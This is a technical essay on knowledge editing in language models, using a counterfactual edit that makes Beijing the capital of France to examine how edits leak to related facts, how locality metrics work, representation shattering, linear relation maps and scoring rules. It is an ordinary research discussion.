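| Capital of China | Presumably another city | Presumably another city | Beijing |

Philosophers have worked for decades on how to decide what else would be true if one fact were different. The best-known proposal, from David Lewis, is to pick the possible world most similar to ours in which the changed fact is true. It is not obvious whether a world with a moved border is more similar to ours than one with a moved government, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues think such comparisons are often impossible to settle. Their Bayesian standard, in which new evidence updates degrees of belief, doesn't remove the difficulty, because the right update depends on what the model believed before the edit, and nobody has measured that.

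An edit usually comes without context. A dataset pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and gives no source, evidence or conversation to help interpret the claim. A person who heard that France's capital was Beijing would ask what had happened, or conclude that the speaker was wrong.

Ye and colleagues observe that edits are underdetermined. Training on one sentence leaves open how the model will complete any longer question, because many different models fit that sentence equally well. In their examples the correct answer is known, and the difficulty is getting a model to give it. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues instead claim that in many cases no answer is correct.

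One option is to settle by convention which facts follow from the edit. RippleEdits uses handwritten rules to decide which relations depend on each other, tests only facts within two steps of the edit, and takes other facts about the new object, such as Beijing's river, from Wikidata. Anyone can check the rules, so two editors can at least agree on scores. But the expected answers assume that the border or the government moved, so a model that reasoned carefully as if the city had moved would lose points.

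Another way is to use only changes that really happened. When Rishi Sunak became prime minister, the identity of the prime minister's spouse was a matter of fact. This makes the objection much less serious for updating a model, which is the main practical reason for editing. It doesn't help with invented edits like Beijing, which researchers use because a model can't already know the answer.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues propose a third approach, building a small artificial world in which the right answer can be calculated. They generated noisy sentences from Wikidata facts, trained a transformer on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. For any edit, the Bayesian model gives exact probabilities for the related facts. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently diverged from these, so unclear grading doesn't fully explain poor generalization. The drawback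 is that this world is far simpler than the one a commercial language model learns about.

A fourth approach is to explain to the model why the fact changed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured how often a model states an edited fact and then contradicts it, which they call self-refutation. Models edited with AlphaEdit did this nearly 30% of the time across plain questions and prompts that gave the old and new answers side by side and asked the model to elaborate on the subject. Li and colleagues also put the new fact at the start of an unedited model's reply and had the model continue. Qwen2.5 7B contradicted the fact 95.6% of the time, but only 6.6% of the time when the prompt also explained the change, for instance that a diplomatic agreement had moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

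Li and colleagues read the 95.6% as a sign of a flaw in any edit that installs a fact without context. A simpler reading is that the unedited model was right to correct a false sentence that someone had put in its reply, because nothing in the prompt suggested that the world had changed. The drop to 6.6% is more useful, and it supports the complaint about missing context, since the model readily accepts the same fact when given a story that makes sense of it.

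Their editing method, CODE, tries to put that explanation into the weights. The unedited model, with the explanation in its prompt, acts as a teacher. A copy without the explanation first trains on the teacher's best lines of reasoning, then writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would give at each word. On MQuAKE's invented edits, CODE reduced self-refutation to between 4.4% and 11.9% and reached 75.3% accuracy on two-step questions.

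An explanation also answers some of the questions in the table of possible worlds. If France moved its government to Beijing after a flood, the river is the Yongding and China keeps its capital. If China ceded the city, the river is still the Yongding, but China presumably needs a new capital. The editor still has to choose an explanation, but can do so before the edit, and the model can then work out consequences that nobody listed.

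## When other countries change too

A model edited to say that France's capital is Beijing should still answer "Berlin" for Germany, but after many edits it doesn't. No explanation of the change to France's capital would give the model a reason to change Germany's. Papers on knowledge editing use the terms "locality" and "specificity" for how well an edit avoids changing unrelated facts.

Activation edits and weight edits leak for much the same reason. A model's vectors for France and Germany point partly in the same direction, and an edit along a direction affects every vector with a component along it. The size of the leak depends on the overlap, and two small examples show how.

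### What a France-to-China swap does to Germany

The coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of the France and China vectors in any activation it receives, including one from the prompt "The capital of Germany is".

Suppose that the France vector v_F and the China vector v_C have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and that Germany's activation is

h = 0.6 v_F + 0.8 u

where u is a direction perpendicular to both that carries what is specific to Germany. The activation contains 0.6 units of France and none of China, so the swap gives

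h_new = 0.6 v_C + 0.8 u

The edit would turn France's activation, v_F, into v_C. It also gives Germany's activation a China component of 0.6, so Germany gets 60% of the change intended for France.

This may or may not change the answer. If the later layers simply chose the country whose vector had the largest dot product with h_new, Germany would score 0.64 and China 0.60, so the model would still answer "Berlin". With an overlap of g instead of 0.6, the scores would be 1 − g² and g, and China would score higher once g passed about 0.62. Two models with nearly the same overlap could therefore give different answers. Doubling the strength of the swap, which flipped more of the 192 trials on Claude, would also double the leak. Germany's activation would become −0.6 v_F + 1.2 v_C + 0.8 u, and China would outscore Germany by 1.2 to 0.28.

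The swap formula can also be written as

h_new − h = (c_F − c_C)(v_C − v_F)

where c_F and c_C are the amounts of France and China in h before the swap. Only the difference between them matters. An activation that overlaps equally with both vectors, perhaps because all it shares with them is being a country, doesn't change at all. Germany changes because it has more in common with France than with China. By the same formula, Japan should move toward France.

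J-lens vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other, because there is one for every token and a model usually has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues describe the vectors as overcomplete and non-orthogonal.

The two-vector swap goes wrong in this example because it has to describe Germany in terms of France and China. A possible fix is to add Germany's vector to the two that the swap reads. Germany's activation then contains exactly one unit of Germany and nothing of France or China, so exchanging France and China doesn't change it, while France still turns into China. Gurnee and colleagues already use a search that picks a small set of J-lens vectors to rebuild an activation, but they use it to list the concepts in the activation, not for the swap, which reads only two vectors. *JLence* mentions the lack of such a search, along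 with model size, as a possible reason why edits to small open models are less selective than edits to Claude.

### The Germany test on open models

*JLence* applied the France-to-China swap to a Germany prompt on the same three models on which it had changed the answers for France.

| Model | Before the swap | After the swap | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | "Berlin" 0.48 | "Berlin" 0.008 | Yes |
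| Qwen2.5 7B | "Berlin" on top | "Beijing" about 0.005 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | "Berlin" 0.58 | "Beijing" 0.72 | Yes |

The most striking result is on Gemma, where "Beijing" became more likely as the capital of Germany (0.72) than as the capital of France (0.42). The overlap example doesn't explain this, because it implies that Germany gets a smaller share of the edit than France. But the final probability also depends on how strongly the rest of the model supports the old answer, and that support may be weaker for Germany. The author concludes that on Gemma the swap turns any European country, not just France, into China. This fits the formula above, in which the leak comes from what Germany shares with France but not with China.

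The leak disappeared at 7 billion parameters and came back at 9 billion, so selectivity didn't improve steadily with size. But size may not be why the leak came back, because Gemma belongs to a different family from the two Qwen models and the swap covered a different range of layers.

The evidence comes from one person's repository and a single prompt on each model, covering one neighboring country and one pair of swapped countries. The author carefully checked the lens code against the models' own outputs, which makes a simple bug less likely.

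The Anthropic paper's appendix shows the result of every swap in the 192 trials. In each grid, the rows are the country in the prompt and the columns are the country swapped in. Every swap therefore changes the country that the prompt names, so the 42 successes out of 48 don't show whether other countries change too. A test for such leaks would name one country in the prompt and swap two others. The same four countries and four templates would allow 48 such tests.

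The closest evidence in that appendix is a control for the experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 has to avoid naming an implied country. Gurnee and colleagues applied an equally large change along the J-lens vector of another concept from the same category, instead of deleting the country's own vector. This also made the model mistakenly name the country slightly more often. Changing one concept's vector therefore seems to affect other concepts in its category a little in Claude, but this experiment only weakened a vector, whereas swapping two vectors also adds a competing answer.

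### Ghana and Nigeria

*Geometric Representations of African Languages* (Said and Shock, 2026) reports evidence of overlap in a larger and newer model, Gemma 4 31B. Said and Shock built a direction for each of Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa by averaging the model's activations over 200 English sentences about the country's culture and subtracting the average over 200 Western counterparts. They then added this direction, multiplied by α, to the residual stream after layer 24 at every position while the model wrote.

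The 40 test prompts don't name any of these countries. One begins "The national football team of this country is affectionately known by the nickname". Without steering, the model answers with Australia's Socceroos. At α = 50, steering with the Nigeria direction produces "Super Eagles" and steering with the Ghana direction produces "Black Stars", both correct. Said and Shock generated five answers per prompt and counted an answer toward a country if either a keyword list or a second language model assigned it to that country.

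Ghana and Nigeria were the most often confused of the four countries. At α = 30, the Ghana direction produced Nigerian content in 39.1% of the answers and Ghanaian content in 38.6%. At α = 50, it produced Ghanaian content in 71% and Nigerian content in 15.0%, while the Nigeria direction produced Ghanaian content in 10.5%.

This could be because Said and Shock built each direction as a difference from Western sentences, so both directions include whatever Ghana and Nigeria share that Western countries lack. Subtracting Nigerian sentences from Ghanaian ones would remove the shared part. Said and Shock mention shared culture as a possible cause, but their experiment doesn't isolate it. They also chose the layer in a pilot that used only Nigeria, which may have favored that country.

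The confusion shrinks as the push gets stronger, whereas a stronger coordinate swap should leak more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of the Ghana direction adds 0.2 to the score for Ghanaian content and 0.12 to the score for Nigerian content, and that Nigeria starts 2.4 ahead because the model has read more about it. At α = 30, both scores are 6. At α = 50, Ghana has 10 and Nigeria has 8.4, which makes Ghanaian content about five times as likely. The overlap is the same at both strengths, but it is easier to see when the push is weak.

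These prompts don't specify a country, so a wrong country here is a milder failure than the output "Beijing" for a prompt that names Germany. But the result shows that two countries' directions can overlap a lot in a model from 2026.

### Germany's share of a weight edit

ROME adds the gap between the new output and the old one to the output for every key, in proportion to how well the key matches its detector. If k\* is France's key and k′ is Germany's, the share of the edit that Germany receives is

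share = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C records how heavily the stored keys use each direction. Take k\* = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.8, 0.6), which both have length 1. If C is the identity matrix, the share is simply their overlap, 0.8.

Now suppose the two numbers tend to rise and fall together across the stored keys, so C has ones on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere.

1. The detector is C⁻¹k\* = (1, −0.6)/0.64.
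2. Its product with Germany's key is (0.8 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.44/0.64.
3. Its product with France's key is 1/0.64.
4. Germany's share is 0.44.

C has almost halved the leak, because the detector now subtracts some of the second number, which is high in Germany's key. But a country with the key (0.8, −0.6), whose overlap with France is also 0.8, would receive a share of 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.16, more than France's own share. ROME's correction reduces the average squared leak over the stored keys, by 36% in this example, though it can increase the leak to a country whose key doesn't fit the usual pattern.

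Huang, Liu and colleagues, who developed the JNO editing method, analyze the problem by splitting the key of a fact to be preserved into a part along the edited key and a remainder perpendicular to it. Germany's key is 0.8 times France's key plus the remainder (0, 0.6). Any matrix that makes the full edit for France also makes 0.8 of it for the first part of Germany's key, and only the matrix's effect on the remainder can cancel this. In the example, the remainder contributed −0.36. The more similar the two keys are, the smaller the remainder is, and the more strongly the matrix has to act on it to preserve Germany's fact.

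They also used facts from RippleEdits to measure how often GPT-J got a preserved fact wrong after an edit when it had answered correctly before. The average over five editing methods was 64.74%. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to plan its edits, did best with 54.46%. AlphaEdit did worst with 71.19%, so its projection evidently does little to protect the facts closest to the edit.

The damage was greater when the preserved facts' keys were closer to the edited fact's key, as the overlap formula predicts, and when the preserved facts were densely clustered. Huang, Liu and colleagues note that these are correlations, since they didn't change the keys. The preserved facts also include other attributes of the edited subject, so the 64.74% covers both leaks to other entities and changes to the subject itself, such as the model no longer giving the euro as France's currency.

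### The neighborhood score

The standard test of whether a weight edit has also changed other facts is CounterFact's neighborhood score. Meng and colleagues collected its 82,650 prompts by finding other subjects that share the edited fact's original answer. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, its neighbors are other things in Paris, such as the Louvre. The model passes if it still assigns "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome" when prompted for the Louvre's location.

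This test catches an edit that has replaced Paris with Rome in general. It can't be used unchanged for France's capital, because no other country has Paris as its capital. Germany wouldn't count as a neighbor, because its original answer is Berlin. To test Germany, a researcher would have to compare "Berlin" with "Beijing" instead.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) reports that even where the test applies, CounterFact fails to detect how poor the specificity of ROME and MEMIT is. The paper introduces a harder test, CounterFact+, which puts the edited fact before the prompt about the neighbor. In the France example, the full prompt would be "The capital of France is Beijing. The capital of Germany is".

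ROME's formula suggests why the extra sentence matters. Without it, the edit can affect Germany only through the overlap between Germany's key and France's. When the sentence is included, the edited matrix receives France's own key and adds the full edit at that position. Attention can then carry this vector to the last token, where the model predicts the capital. The sentence also puts the word "Beijing" in the prompt, which could lead an unedited model to give that answer too, so a fair comparison gives the unedited model the same prompt. This situation can arise in ordinary use, since a conversation about France may well turn to Germany.

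Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change had less of this problem than ROME and MEMIT, but it handles rewordings worse. Both differences may come from how broadly an edit responds to France. An edit that responds in nearly every context carries over well to new wordings, but it also takes effect when France is only mentioned in passing.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* makes a second proposal, which is to compare all possible answers instead of two. Its neighborhood KL divergence measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and unedited models' probabilities for the next token. The invented probabilities below for "The capital of Germany is" show what each score detects.

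| | "Berlin" | "Beijing" | "Paris" | Other | "Berlin" beats "Beijing"? | "Berlin" on top? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Edit A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | 0.60 |
| Edit B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | Yes | No | 1.80 |
| Edit C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.08 | No | No | 1.92 |

Edit A badly weakens the right answer but still passes both yes-or-no tests. Edit B makes the model give Paris as Germany's capital, and the two-answer comparison misses this because Paris isn't one of the two answers. The divergence detects a change in every case, but it doesn't identify what changed, and a researcher still has to decide how much change is acceptable.

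*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) makes this criticism in general terms. It defines specificity as how similar the model's behavior is before and after the edit on a question the edit shouldn't affect. Scores based on the correct answer reduce the model's whole output to one number and then to a pass or fail, and the paper constructs a case in which such a score stays high although the model's behavior has changed substantially. It draws a comparison with knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns more from a large model's full probabilities than from its single best answer.

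A score based on the correct answer can also hide changes when the unedited model is wrong. Unedited GPT-2 XL fails more than a fifth of the neighborhood prompts. ROME's score is less than three points lower, but an edit that broke many answers and accidentally fixed nearly as many others could produce the same drop. Comparing the edited and unedited models prompt by prompt would show whether this happened.

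Practice has changed less than the criticism might suggest. Fang and colleagues still used the two-answer comparison for AlphaEdit's CounterFact results in 2024. *MuEdit* (2026) scores locality on zsRE and a Chinese dataset by whether the answer that should stay is the model's most likely token. Edit B fails this stricter test, but Edit A still passes.

### Representation shattering

A leak may also do more than change individual answers. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied how editing affects the arrangement of related entities inside a model. Language models often represent related things with vectors that form a recognizable shape. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a ring.

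To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers built an artificial world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three separate rings in random order. Each fact gives the entity one to four steps away from another in either direction, so "two steps clockwise from entity 5" has one right answer. They trained a small two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, and its internal vectors came to form rings as well. The model also got 94% to 99% of the facts it had never seen directly right, such as an entity's anticlockwise neighbor when the training data gave only the clockwise one.

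They then edited single facts. Some edits corrected a fact the model had wrong, and others replaced a correct answer with an entity one to four steps away from it. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on inferred facts about a ring that the editor neither edited nor tried to protect.

| Method | Correcting a wrong fact | 1 step away | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
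|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −22.0 | −1.8 | −67.3 | −76.3 | −78.2 |
| MEMIT | −6.7 | −1.4 | −52.4 | −64.7 | −71.0 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.9 | −1.0 | −48.1 | −60.4 | −66.8 |
| PMET | −2.1 | −1.1 | −44.1 | −44.8 | −53.3 |

Even a true correction by ROME lowered the score by 22 points. Inserting a false fact two steps from the truth destroyed most of the model's knowledge of an unrelated ring. PMET, which also edits MLP weights, did only somewhat less damage.

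Nishi and colleagues measure the damage to the arrangement itself with the matrix D of distances between every pair of entities. If D₀ is the matrix before the edit and D\* the one after, the distortion is

R = ‖D\* − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose France and Germany are 1 apart and both are 4 from China. If an edit moves only France, to a point between the other two that is 3 from Germany and 1 from China, R is 0.63. If the edit also drags Germany to within 2 of China, with France halfway between them, R is again 0.63. R therefore can't tell an intended move from a leak in this example, but with 2,048 entities one entity's move counts for little.

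In the artificial world, ROME distorted the untouched ring about twelve times as much with a two-step edit as with a one-step edit. Among the corrective edits, the amount of distortion closely predicted the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering and believe it causes the loss, though they don't claim to have proved it.

ROME's formula partly explains why distance matters. An edit to France changes Germany's output by a fraction of the gap between France's new output and its old one. That fraction depends only on the two countries' keys, so it is the same whether the new capital is London or Beijing, but the gap is presumably larger for a more distant answer. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the jump in damage between one step and two is much too steep for simple proportion.

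The artificial world is tiny and its facts are unusually interconnected, so the size of these losses probably doesn't carry over to real models, though the pattern seems to. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to install 36 false facts about the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct, such as that August (one month off) or June (three months off) comes eight months after January. The ring of months became more distorted as the error grew, and the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark fell gradually.

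Nishi and colleagues also used ROME to move Paris to a different country in GPT-2 XL, and looked at the vectors for France, Spain, Italy, Germany, the United Kingdom and the five largest cities of each. Moving Paris to Spain made the vectors of all 25 cities and all five countries collapse toward one another. Moving it to the United Kingdom, which is farther from France among the model's vectors, distorted them more. When they repeated this for each of the 25 cities, moving a city to the farthest country caused about 1.15 times as much distortion as moving it to the nearest. The difference is small, and they call these results preliminary. They also measured distances between vectors rather than the model's answers, so we can't tell from the collapse whether the edited GPT-2 XL would still put Munich in Germany.

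## Why shared relations and one-off facts respond differently

A model that can name two hundred capitals may have learned one operation, "give the capital of this country", that works on any country, or it may have memorized two hundred separate pairs. If it learned one operation, an entity swap from France to China should change its answer from Paris to Beijing. A one-off fact, such as France's gift of the Statue of Liberty, has no shared operation for the swap to act on.

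### One vector for "capital of"

The idea that a relation can be a single vector predates the transformer. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes models that learn one fixed vector per word, in which Paris − France + Italy gives Rome. The difference Paris − France works as a "capital of" vector that one can add to any country's vector.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the same thing inside language models. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one solved example and then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they applied the unembedding to the last token's vector. The top-ranked token was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The country also came before the capital in larger models, up to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

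An MLP only adds to the residual stream, so its output at layer 19 is a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Suppose vectors had two numbers, with Poland at (1, 0), Warsaw at (1, 2), China at (−1, 0) and Beijing at (−1, 2). Adding (0, 2) then turns Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing.

To test this, Merullo and colleagues saved the vector and put it into prompts that had nothing to do with capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The unedited model continued with "China". When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model continued with "Beijing".

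Across 248 countries and territories, the capital vector raised the right capital from about tenth place to about third. The right capital reached first place in only 21.3% of cases, compared with 53.5% for a vector that capitalizes words. In about 37% of cases the capital vector had no real effect, and the top word usually remained the country. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries that rarely appeared in its training data. In other cases the model gave the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. On GPT-J, the effect on capitals was only weakly positive, possibly because the right layers differ from model to model.

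A single added vector also works poorly for some relations. Argentina and Spain should both lead to "Spanish", but adding the same vector to two different starting points gives two different results. The model could still answer correctly if both results were close enough to "Spanish", so this makes a single vector less suitable but doesn't rule it out. Merullo and colleagues tested country-to-language and two other relations in which several subjects share an answer, and the subject never became the top prediction before the answer did. GPT-2 Medium still got 71.2% of the language questions right, so it must have answered them some other way.

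Attention heads can also supply a vector for a task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) averages each head's output over many prompts for one task, measures how much inserting that average helps the model recover the right answer, and sums the averages of the most helpful heads. Adding this sum, the function vector, to the residual stream on an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task. The vector therefore represents the question without any particular country, much like the vectors that Variengien and Winsor moved between prompts.

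The choice of heads may not matter much. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead picks the heads whose output differs most from what an average over contexts predicts. On a task labeled "language", the two methods agreed on only two heads out of ten. When both used plain averages, the new choice scored 0.40 and the old one 0.27.

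### One matrix for "capital of"

Multiplying by a matrix, unlike adding a vector, can remove a difference between two subjects. If Argentina is (1, 1) and Spain is (1, −1), a matrix that keeps the first number and drops the second gives the same output for both.

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether such a matrix can stand in for most of the network. The group includes two of the three developers of REMEDI. For each relation they looked for a map

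o ≈ βWs + b

where s is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer and o is the final vector from which the model reads its answer. W is a Jacobian, like the one in the J-lens, but they averaged it over eight prompts about a single relation instead of a thousand unrelated texts. The vector b is the average of what W leaves unexplained. The number β, 2.25 for GPT-J, makes the map steeper, because the Jacobian understates how much the output changes from one subject to another. For capitals, the true change was about 4.2 times the estimate.

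The tests covered 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, and used only facts that the model already knew. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same next token as the whole model for most new subjects. On "The capital of X is", the map matched GPT-J 84% of the time, and rewordings of the template gave between 84% and 87%.

That result rests on only 24 countries. Each trial used eight to estimate the map and tested it on the other 16. Hernandez and colleagues repeated the trial 24 times with different random choices of the eight, which makes the result depend less on any one choice but adds no countries.

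Some relations have no such map. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Most of the worst cases were relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

Later work has mostly refined this account. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear maps work very well for relations between word forms. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter standard at every layer, requiring a linear classifier on the subject's vector to reproduce the model's probabilities exactly over a chosen set of answers.

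Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, cast doubt on whether each map belongs to one relation. They applied every relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties. For example, the map for a capital city's country and the map for a food's country both extract something like "country of X". They could also compress the whole collection heavily without losing much accuracy, and the maps generalized only to relations with similar meanings. The operation that finds Beijing may therefore be less specific than "capital of", perhaps closer to "main city of", which would give the same answer for France but a different one for Australia.

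### Running the map backwards

If the map is a good description of what the model does, one can invert it to work out which change at "France" produces "Beijing". Hernandez and colleagues take the final vector o from the run on France and the final vector o′ from a run on China, and compute

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The edit adds Δs to the vector at "France", and the remaining layers then finish the computation. The edit succeeds only if the new answer becomes the most likely next token.

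The full inverse works badly because it magnifies noise. Suppose W multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 0.01, and the output has to change by (−4, 0.1), where the 0.1 is noise. The inverse gives an input change of (−2, 10), where the 10 comes entirely from noise. Hernandez and colleagues therefore keep only the directions that W amplifies most, which in this case gives (−2, 0).

| Relation (GPT-J) | Map agrees with the model (%) | Inverted map changes the answer (%) |
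|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 93 | 97 |
| Capital of a country | 84 | 94 |
| Sport of an athlete | 78 | 90 |
| Occupation of a person | 41 | 55 |

Across all 47 relations, the edits tended to work better where the map fit better (a correlation of 0.84). On almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the map agreed with the model. An approximate map is evidently good enough to guide an edit, even when it can't reproduce all the model's answers.

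Hernandez and colleagues compared their edits with an entity swap in one state, which replaces the subject's whole vector. On the relations they plotted, the two methods succeeded about equally often at every layer. But the inverted map makes a smaller change than a swap because it doesn't alter any direction that W ignores, so in principle it edits only an attribute. They scored only the relation they were editing and judged the rest of the output by reading samples, so we don't know whether France would keep its language. The findings of Christ and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, because maps that share broad properties probably depend on some of the same directions.

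### What the model still has to memorize

The word "France" doesn't make "Paris" predictable. A few capitals follow from the country's name, such as Mexico City and Singapore, and most past tenses follow from the verb, but a model must store each of the other capitals and irregular past tenses separately, which is the argument for lookup. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how models store facts by using another task where the name doesn't predict the answer, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They mostly failed to work out how the lookup happens inside the MLPs.

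Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) write in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that the mechanisms of fact storage are still unclear. They study the problem by constructing MLPs that hold a given set of key–value pairs, rather than by taking a trained model apart.

Lookup and a shared operation are compatible if they happen at different stages. Hernandez and colleagues estimated the capital map from eight countries. It also worked on other countries, so it can't contain their capitals, and the information that leads to Beijing must already be in the vector for China. When they applied maps to the subject's input vector, before any layer had processed it, the maps did much worse. So the early layers must look up facts about China one by one and write them into its vector in a common format. A shared operation would then read the capital from that vector. This matches the enrichment step that Geva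 and colleagues describe.

The vector that Merullo and colleagues found may work differently, since it acts on a representation of the country at the end of the prompt. In that case, the country-capital pairs would be stored in the arrangement of the vectors, with each capital at roughly the same distance and direction from its country. Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear how their mechanism relates to the one Geva and colleagues found. Chughtai and colleagues found that several mechanisms add to the same answer, so a model could well use both.

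### When the prompt gives the wrong capital

If a model memorizes capitals one by one, it should learn some better than others, and the better-learned ones should be harder to override. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. They paired nearly every country with every other country's capital, for 62,992 prompts in total, and counted how often the model's sentence contained the false city and how often the true one.

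Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, followed the prompt 26% of the time and its memory 43% of the time. Together these account for only 69% of the answers, which seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that the models give one of the two cities at least 80% of the time.

Yu and colleagues then counted how often each country and city appears in the Pile, the 210 million documents used to train the Pythia models. The model gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the Pile, and it accepted the false city less often when that city was common. For example, it accepted Beijing, in the most frequent tenth of cities, less readily than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, relied more on memory, and this appeared first with the most frequent countries.

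Based on these results, "The capital of France is Beijing" should be among the hardest false statements to get a model of this kind to accept. However, part of the effect may arise because the test included countries whose capitals a small model may never have learned, so it had no stored answer to conflict with the prompt.

The effect of frequency also seems to depend on very few parts of the network. Yu and colleagues found one attention head in Pythia-1.4b that consistently pushed the model toward the memorized capital. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to 86.2% and cut the share from memory to 4%, and the frequency of the country and the city then made almost no difference. Strengthening the head raised the share of memorized answers only to 50%. The head mainly promotes words related to geography, and the −0.7 scaling did not work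 on CounterFact, whose facts cover many other subjects.

Even when a model repeats a false capital, it may not have lost the true one. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then had it complete the sentence a third time. The true answer was the model's top choice for only 2% of these prompts, but applying the relation's linear map to the last mention of the subject gave the true answer for 54%. A false statement in the prompt apparently leaves the subject's vector mostly intact and supplies the new answer by another route. Merullo and colleagues also saw the answer come by another route when the statement was true. When the prompt already contained "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", the step in which "Poland" ranks first disappeared, and attention seemed to copy the answer from the prompt.

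### What a France-to-China swap should change

An entity swap should change the capital whether the model computes it or looks it up. Given China, a shared operation would return Beijing, and a lookup table would return China's entry, which is also Beijing. The 42 successes in 48 country trials on Claude, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, show that the model reads the country from the same place for several relations, but not which method it uses to get the capital. The relation doesn't have to be linear for a swap to work. Swapping one company for another should also change the chief executive, as long as the model has learned who runs each.

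What matters more for a swap is whether the new entity has an answer at all.

| Prompt, with France swapped for China | Predicted answer | Tested in the 192 trials or by *JLence*? |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Beijing | Yes, in both |
| The currency of France is the | yuan | Yes, by *JLence* |
| Before the euro, France used the | Unclear, since China never adopted the euro | No |
| France gave the Statue of Liberty to the | Probably still "United States" | No |

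The euro example shows that many countries can share a relation that still fails for a particular swap. Swapping France for Germany or Italy has an obvious right answer, because Germany had the mark and Italy the lira. The 192 trials leave out swaps where the relation fails by design, because they combine every template with every argument in its category.

The swap should also leave the answer about the Statue of Liberty unchanged for another reason. A one-off fact usually names the thing that makes it unique, and here the statue by itself is enough to suggest the United States. On the additive account of recall, removing France takes away one contribution to the answer and leaves the statue's, so the answer could stay the same even if the swap worked perfectly.

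A researcher can check what a perfect swap should do by typing "China gave the Statue of Liberty to the" into the unedited model. If the model also answers "United States", the researcher can't use the one-off question to tell a successful swap from one that did nothing.

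## Grading the answers

An edited model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and researchers use these probabilities to decide whether the edit worked. There are several rules for this, and the same edited model can pass under one and fail under another. Two papers' reports of 90% "efficacy" may therefore be based on quite different measures.

### Scoring rules

Suppose an editor has tried to make Beijing the capital of France, and the model completes "The capital of France is" with these invented probabilities:

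| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Beijing" (new answer) | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| "Paris" (old answer) | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| "Shanghai" | 0.001 | 0.35 |
| All others | 0.198 | 0.10 |

The most lenient common rule counts an edit as a success if the new answer is more likely than the old one. Meng and colleagues scored CounterFact this way, and much later work has done the same. This edit succeeds under that rule because "Beijing" has a probability of 0.30 and "Paris" has 0.25. It fails under top-1 scoring because the model's most likely answer is "Shanghai".

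A researcher can also report how much the edit changed the answer's log-probability. For "Beijing", it rose by ln(0.30/0.001) = 5.7. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) uses a related measure, the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, which rose from −6.7 to 0.2 in the example. Both measures detect edits that push in the right direction but not far enough, which the yes-or-no rules miss. But they can make a trivial effect look large. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 adds 4.6 to the log-probability, while a rise from 0.30 to 0.90 adds only 1.1, though only the second would change what a user sees.

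The remaining option is to let the model write text and then grade that text. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, this model writes "Shanghai", which any sensible grader would mark wrong. Suppose instead that the token with probability 0.35 is "the". The three rules based on probabilities give the same results as before, but the model may go on to write "the city of Beijing", which is correct. Top-1 scoring can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient.

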